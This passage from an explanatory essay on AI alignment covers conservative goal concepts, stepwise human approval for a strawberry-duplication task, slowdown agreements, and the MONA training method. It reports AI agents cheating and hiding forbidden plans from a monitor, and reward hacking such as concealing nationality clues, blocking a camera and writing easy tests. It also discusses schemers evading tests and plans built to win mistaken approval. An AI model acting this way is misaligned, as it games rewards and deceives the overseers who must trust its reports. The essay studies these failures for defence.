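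The objection isn't decisive by itself, because the first AI can be fairly weak, and people have a better chance of checking a weak AI than a superintelligence. A monitor caught Chen and colleagues' agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

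Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are more worried about honest mistakes. Much of alignment research consists of judgments that people make badly and can't easily check, such as what a test on today's models implies about future ones. An AI trained to satisfy human reviewers will make fewer of the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones they miss. Later experiments usually expose errors in physics, but people might discover an error in alignment research only after deploying a dangerous AI.

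Combining the evidence is just as difficult. Suppose that an AI is as likely to be scheming as not, and that it passes five tests, each of which catches a schemer 80% of the time and never flags an AI that isn't scheming. If the tests are independent, the chance that the AI is scheming falls to about 0.03%. If the tests share one blind spot, so that a schemer who passes the first passes the rest, the chance is still about 17%. AIs with the same training may well design tests with the same blind spots, and a report that treated those tests as independent would be far too confident even if every result in it were correct.

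A conservative goal concept wouldn't help much here. People could show an AI thousands of good papers and safety reports, but a convincing, mistaken report would look very much like them, so the AI might deliver it even if the result was disastrous. In the strawberry task, by contrast, the AI might refuse a harmless result because it was new.

### How far had agreements to slow down gone?

By late 2026, many of the people building advanced AI said they wanted to slow down, but no government had required it. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development on one Saturday in September, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Later that month, six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. They also report the launch of Team Human, a public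 campaign for an international agreement to slow AI development.

On 3 December, the signatories set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists an external auditor by the end of the year and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. None of the reported milestones limits how fast a company may develop AI.

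The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two presidents met that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement. It also reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, while Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress,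 wants to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence.

Anthropic took the strongest unilateral measures. On 30 November, it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far an AI's intelligence may exceed that of humans. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller research projects continued during the delay. According to the same article, Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough and wants federal legislation.

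Six weeks is about a seventeenth of the two years Yudkowsky allows before others catch up, and it applies to only one company. In Arbital's deck-of-cards analogy, it slightly slows the dealing. The talks between governments could lead to something larger, but sharing test methods and reporting accidents are ways to develop AI more carefully, and a country can do both without slowing development.

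### What a halt would need

Yudkowsky and Soares now want much more than this. In their 2025 book, they call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The goal state needs no new technology, since data centres that aren't training AI are already ordinary. In one recent example of deliberate restraint, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, although this weakened its competitive position somewhat, Business Standard reports. A halt would extend that restraint to every company and country, with inspectors to confirm it.

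This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak pivotal acts, because he was talking about acts that people can't perform without AI, and governments could agree to a halt without it. An AI might help with the inspections, for example by searching records of chip sales or electricity use for hidden data centres, and a conservative goal concept would hardly hinder that work. If a halt is possible, though, preventing a catastrophe doesn't require anyone to risk building an AI powerful enough to burn the GPUs.

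It is less clear whether a halt would count as pivotal. Arbital treats a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case, and a treaty would be weaker. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that if all the powerful groups held back together, they would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

A rough calculation shows why software matters. Suppose that inspectors can find any computer with at least a thousandth of the power that a dangerous AI requires today, and that better algorithms halve the requirement every year. The requirement falls below what the inspectors can find after

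log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 years

Both numbers are invented, and slower progress in software would lengthen the delay in proportion. A ten-year delay would still be very valuable to alignment researchers, and it wouldn't require anyone to emulate a human brain. To make the halt last longer, governments would also have to restrict research on algorithms. That would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count, because a new algorithm may exist only in somebody's notebook.

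## Can people extend a conservative goal one approved step at a time?

People could probably lead a conservative AI a long way beyond its first examples by approving one new step at a time. The strawberry task suits this approach fairly well, because most of its stages produce tissue that a laboratory can test. The approach gets riskier as the number of steps grows, and it fails wherever people can't tell a good step from a bad one.

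Arbital describes two jobs for a conservative planner. It can look for a plan with few or no unfamiliar steps, or it can look for the best plan and report the unfamiliar steps for a person to check. If building a burrito with a nanomachine had fewer side effects than any plan involving a kitchen, the AI would report the nanomachine as the critical step and wait. The article doesn't say what happens after the person approves. But it calls a plan conservative if it resembles parts of earlier approved plans, so an approved step would naturally become a precedent. The procedure would look roughly like this:

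1. The AI plans as far as the first unfamiliar step and reports it, along with the result it expects.
2. A person approves the step, rejects it or asks for a smaller one.
3. The AI carries out an approved step in a closed laboratory, and people examine the result.
4. If they are satisfied, the step and its result join the approved examples.

In the typicality model, each new example raises the score of results slightly further out.

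*Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* describes a simple version of this, in which a classifier first predicts intermediate concepts and then the answer. The classifier gives no answer when it is too uncertain, but a person can confirm whether a doubtful concept is present, which lets it handle more cases while staying above a minimum accuracy. That person only has to recognise a concept, whereas a person approving a step towards duplicating a strawberry has to judge something nobody has done.

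### From two cells to a whole fruit

The strawberry project might go through these stages:

| Stage | What is new | Nearest approved example |
|---|---|---|
| Join two living cells | A firm bond between their walls | Cells printed in gel |
| Build two matching clumps of ten cells | The match | Two joined cells |
| Build two matching slices of flesh | Firm tissue with air pockets | Matching clumps |
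| Run a vessel through each slice | A continuous tube | Matching slices |
| Build one whole fruit | All the parts together | Slices with vessels |
| Build two matching fruits | Matching at full size | Matching slices and a whole fruit |

An AI that judges strawberries in pairs would probably reject the last row if someone asked for it on the first day. But by the time the AI reaches that row, people have approved several matching pairs, starting with clumps small enough for them to inspect every cell. The match is no longer unprecedented, so a conservative goal concept might accept it.

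The AI also has to get from ten cells to about 3.3 million, or 330,000 times as many. This would take six steps if each made the tissue ten times larger, 19 if each doubled it, and 134 if each enlarged it by a tenth. With smaller steps, each task is more like the one before it, but people have to approve more of them.

Some steps can't be divided into smaller ones. Two loose cells either form a living bond or they don't, so there is no intermediate stage for people to approve. The project would therefore include at least a few real jumps.

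### How errors add up

Suppose that each approved step has a small probability *q* of containing a harmful flaw that nobody notices, independently of the others. The probability of at least one such flaw in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If *q* is 1%, the chance of at least one flaw in 100 steps is 63%. To keep that chance down to 1%, people would have to reduce *q* a hundredfold, to about 0.01%.

Many small steps can still be safer than one large step. Enlarging the tissue tenfold takes about 24 small steps. If each has a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw is 21%. A single large step is riskier if there is more than a 21% chance that it has a harmful flaw people would miss.

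The independence assumption could be wrong in either direction. If the same gap in people's knowledge causes all the mistakes, they will tend to occur together. The chance of at least one flaw is then lower than 63%, but a project with one flaw probably has several. Later stages can also expose earlier mistakes. For example, a weak bond between two cells might pass its first test and then tear when the AI builds a slice. If later work exposes 90% of the flaws in time, the chance that at least one survives 100 steps falls from 63% to about 10%.

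Most flaws in the tissue itself would be harmless, because people could throw the tissue away. A flaw in the method of making it could be much worse. Suppose the AI bonds cells with an engineered microbe that also attacks living plants, and people approve the microbe because they test only the bond. The microbe is now a precedent, so the AI has no reason to report it again and uses it at every later stage. People would need to re-examine old approvals, especially before using a method on a larger scale.

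### How approved steps drift

Even if people judge every step correctly, the project can reach a result they wouldn't have agreed to. Suppose that each result shares 95% of its features with the one before, and that the features that change are chosen at random. After 14 steps, less than half of the original features remain, and after 100 steps only 0.6% do, even though the AI has always stayed close to an approved example.

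Side effects can drift in the same way. If the AI starts with one laboratory bench and asks for a tenth more equipment at each step, no request looks unreasonable. After 100 steps it has the equivalent of almost 14,000 benches. Someone who would have refused 14,000 benches on the first day may approve the last request because it adds only a tenth to what the AI already has.

People could set some limits at the start and measure all later changes from that point. A cap of 20 benches would stop this kind of growth, whatever anyone approved along the way. However, a cap only covers quantities that somebody thought to measure. The AI could compare each new result with the first examples as well as the latest ones, but then it would eventually refuse to go on, and people would still have their original problem.

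Some drift is useful, because people don't always know what they want before they see it. *Agile Deliberation* describes a system that helps people define a category of images, such as those a content moderator wants to catch. It shows them borderline cases and adjusts the classifier as their idea of the category develops. Someone ordering the strawberries might similarly discover at the slice stage that "identical" needs a tolerance for air pockets. It can be hard to tell whether such a change clarifies the original order or gradually abandons it.

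### Can people judge the steps?

Yudkowsky gave Harris a reason to doubt that people can extend a conservative goal this way. In MIRI's transcript, he imagines showing people in the Middle Ages how to cool a room. They might understand wet towels, because evaporation from a towel works like sweat. But they wouldn't recognize the design for an air conditioner with a compressor as a solution, or know that it worked any better than drawing a mystic pentagram, because it relies on laws of physics they hadn't discovered.

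He was arguing that a superintelligence could manipulate people in ways they couldn't foresee, so applying the example to approvals is an inference, though it fits well. A person reading the AI's plan for bonding cells might be in the same position as a medieval reader of the air conditioner's design.

The usual reply is that checking can be easier than inventing. Medieval people couldn't have designed an air conditioner, but if someone had built one and supplied the power, they would have noticed that the room was cooler without needing to understand the compressor.

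This reply works for the goal state but less well for side effects, which can take decades to discover even when people can check within a minute that a machine works. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because they were much less poisonous than the gases already in use. Engineers understood well how they cooled a room, but the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not warn until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

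For the strawberries, a physical test would settle some questions and not others:

| Question | Would a physical test settle it? |
|---|---|
| Do the two cells hold together? | Yes. Pull them apart and measure the force. |
| Do the clumps of ten cells match? | Yes. A microscope can image every cell. |
| Does the vessel carry water? | Yes. Push dyed water through it. |
| Do the two whole fruits match? | Only indirectly, by slicing other pairs. |
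| Is the new microbe harmless outdoors? | No. Tests on a few plants give only partial evidence. |
| Does the AI's new control software do anything else? | No. It might behave differently after the test. |

Slicing 999 of 1,000 finished pairs is still quite a strong test. If all of them match, people can be about 95% confident that the process fails less than 0.3% of the time. They would have to pick the pairs at random after the AI had finished, so that it couldn't take special care with the ones they would slice.

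Christiano has described the choice people face when they can't test an AI's proposal. Suppose an AI designs a particle accelerator and supports the design with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and give up much of what the AI could do for them. Approving a proposal to see what happens is fine when it involves two cells in a dish, but not when it involves releasing a microbe.

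### Predicting approval instead of asking

Christiano's alternative is an AI that estimates how highly its user, after thinking about it at length, would rate each possible action, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A discussion on Arbital uses the example of an order to paint all the cars pink. The AI treats the order as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve. It also learns from the user's rejections to avoid plans with huge side effects.

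His practical reason for preferring predictions is that constant consultation "will rapidly become impractical", as he wrote under Arbital's article on task-directed AI. People may need to consult other AIs before answering, and those AIs may need to consult people too, so the effort can grow exponentially.

In the strawberry project, 134 approvals at three days each would take one reviewer a little over a year. If each approval depended on ten smaller ones, and each of those on another ten, the total would be almost 15,000 approvals, which would take the reviewer more than 120 years. Several reviewers could share the work, but the AI would still be waiting most of the time.

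Christiano's compromise starts with an AI that works safely by consulting people. He would replace it with one that asks a person only occasionally and otherwise acts on the answer it predicts. He claims that the new AI won't fail catastrophically unless it predicts badly or the original AI would have failed too. In an essay on Arbital, he adds that even a very rough model of people is enough to predict that they wouldn't approve of being killed. He accepts that such an AI has only as much foresight as its user, so the user has to be within "striking distance" of the AI's ability. He thinks it would be fine if a person took a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds.

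The user's ratings have to show how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, but believes that its user knows whether it will. If the user always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the AI drives across. Christiano argues that the user should rate a collapse far below a delay. Yes-or-no approvals of laboratory steps have the same problem, because a wasteful step and a deadly one get the same rejection.

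Yudkowsky objects that an AI can predict approval perfectly and still do terrible harm. In the discussion on task-directed AI, he suggests that a powerful search would find a plan that people would approve by mistake and that would kill them. Suppose that one plan in a million is both harmful and convincing. A person who reviews a few ordinary plans will almost certainly never see one. An AI that searches a billion plans for the one most likely to be approved will have about a thousand of these harmful plans among its options.

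Earlier in the same discussion, Christiano had accepted that something might go wrong if an AI optimised its plans for getting past a filter, but he thought such optimisation should never happen. In his proposal, the AI predicts which instructions a person would give, and people don't normally give instructions that lead to their own deaths. Ryan Carey, who commented on Christiano's essay, thought this could work if the AI only chose from actions that people normally take. If it searched for the best action instead, he expected the strange and dangerous cases to return.

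Small errors repeated over many rounds are a separate problem. Yudkowsky (2015) imagines an important remark that a person would make at least once in 100 rounds of instructions. In any given round, the person most likely won't make it, so it is reasonable for an AI predicting them to leave it out. But an AI that leaves it out all 100 times may cause a catastrophe. He expected Christiano to reply that by the hundredth round, a good predictor should realise the remark is overdue. That wouldn't help if there were no final round, only a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds.

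The two views are closer than they sound. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that can reliably predict its orders in every case could probably skip most of the consultation. But he doesn't expect the AIs people ought to build to have that ability at the most critical moments.

The strawberry task supports his doubt. People have approved plenty of experiments on plant cells, so an AI could predict their views on routine culture work. It would have much less evidence of their views on a new kind of bond between cells, where a mistake would matter most. Asking people about randomly chosen steps wouldn't help much either. If five steps out of thousands are dangerous and the AI asks about 1% of its steps, it has only about a 5% chance of asking about any of the five. The AI would do better to combine Christiano's proposal with the reporting of unfamiliar steps, by predicting people's answers on routine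 steps and asking about the rest.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method with a similar aim. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an AI to choose actions that maximise the total of its rewards, now and later:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ sets how heavily later rewards count. An AI trained this way can learn to do something in the first step that makes a later reward easier to get, even if people would object. The researchers call this multi-step reward hacking. With MONA, the AI is trained on each step separately and tries to maximise only

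r(now) + approval(now)

The approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. The AI can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

The team at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments, giving both methods the same rewards.

- In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its code earned high rewards but did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. The MONA version earned less reward and wrote better code.
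- In the second, a model rewrote loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide clues about nationality in the tone of its summaries. MONA didn't.
- The third was a tiny grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. An agent with ordinary training blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes to score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one.

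To leave the programming model room to improve, the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer". In one run of the loan experiment, they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the clues. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether monitoring causes models to hide things.

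How much MONA reduces performance depends on the task, and the researchers don't give a single figure. On the loans, MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, which is what people wanted. The reduction would be larger on a task where nobody understands the best strategy. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because an overseer wouldn't have approved it. They think the method is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intend it for much stronger ones.

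A new way to bond strawberry cells might be this kind of move. The researchers would let the AI explain its idea before asking for approval. But they warn that this makes it easier for the AI to win approval for a single bad step with a persuasive argument, and MONA doesn't protect against bad behaviour that takes only one step.

The approval also has to be based on a forecast of how a step will turn out, rather than on the actual outcome. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers let a second, unchanging model finish each task and used its result as the approval. The AI soon learned to pass hidden clues about nationality to that model. In the strawberry project, people could test a bond between two cells in the laboratory and reward the AI for that step. But if they also based the reward on how well the finished fruit did months later, the AI would again have a reason to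 choose early steps that made later tests come out well. They could still use the later tests to decide whether to continue the project.

In the camera experiment, the researchers also made the overseer's forecasts less accurate. The agent then had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but it cheated again if it planned too far ahead. Even when the forecasts were very inaccurate, there was still a range of intermediate planning lengths at which the agent did the task without cheating.

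In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, tested MONA with an imperfect overseer. In data released by the original team, an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent, which had a perfect overseer, never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced that overseer with a pair of models that learned from examples to predict good behaviour and cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

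The comparison isn't fair, because the best version trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath attributes the poor result mainly to too little training. The agent also mostly fails to do anything, so the fact that it doesn't cheat is weak evidence that the overseer makes it safe. The experiment leaves open whether a learned overseer can be both safe and useful, even on a grid of 16 squares.

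### When a concept stops fitting

All of these methods assume that people and the AI still mean the same thing by the words in the order. Stuart Armstrong has worked on what happens when they don't. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he uses "model splintering" for cases where the concepts behind an AI's goals break down. In his example from physics, physicists gave up the ether, the substance they once thought carried light, without having to throw out all the physics they had built around it. Concept extrapolation means carrying a goal over to the new situation in a similar way.

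The meaning of "matching" would probably become ambiguous as the strawberry project moved to larger pieces. In a clump of ten cells, "the same place" is easy to define. In a whole fruit, soft tissue sags, so two corresponding cells can have the same neighbours but differ by half a millimetre in their distance from the stem. An AI could then match either the cells' neighbours or their distances from the stem. The approved clumps don't show which one people want, because at that size matching one also matched the other.

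In 2023, Armstrong and his colleagues published a test of their approach in CoinRun, a simple video game. During training, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so an agent can't tell whether its goal is to reach the coin or the right-hand end. When researchers move the coin, ordinary agents often run straight past it. Armstrong's team reported that their agent could go for the coin without any new rewards in the changed levels. That is encouraging, but the game has only a couple of plausible goals, and the method's inventors ran the test themselves.

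An AI building strawberries would face far more possible meanings, and some of them might not occur to it. But when it notices that two meanings give different results, asking people which one they meant is much better than asking whether they approve of the step. For example, it could show them one pair of slices that matches by neighbours and another that matches by distance, and let them choose.
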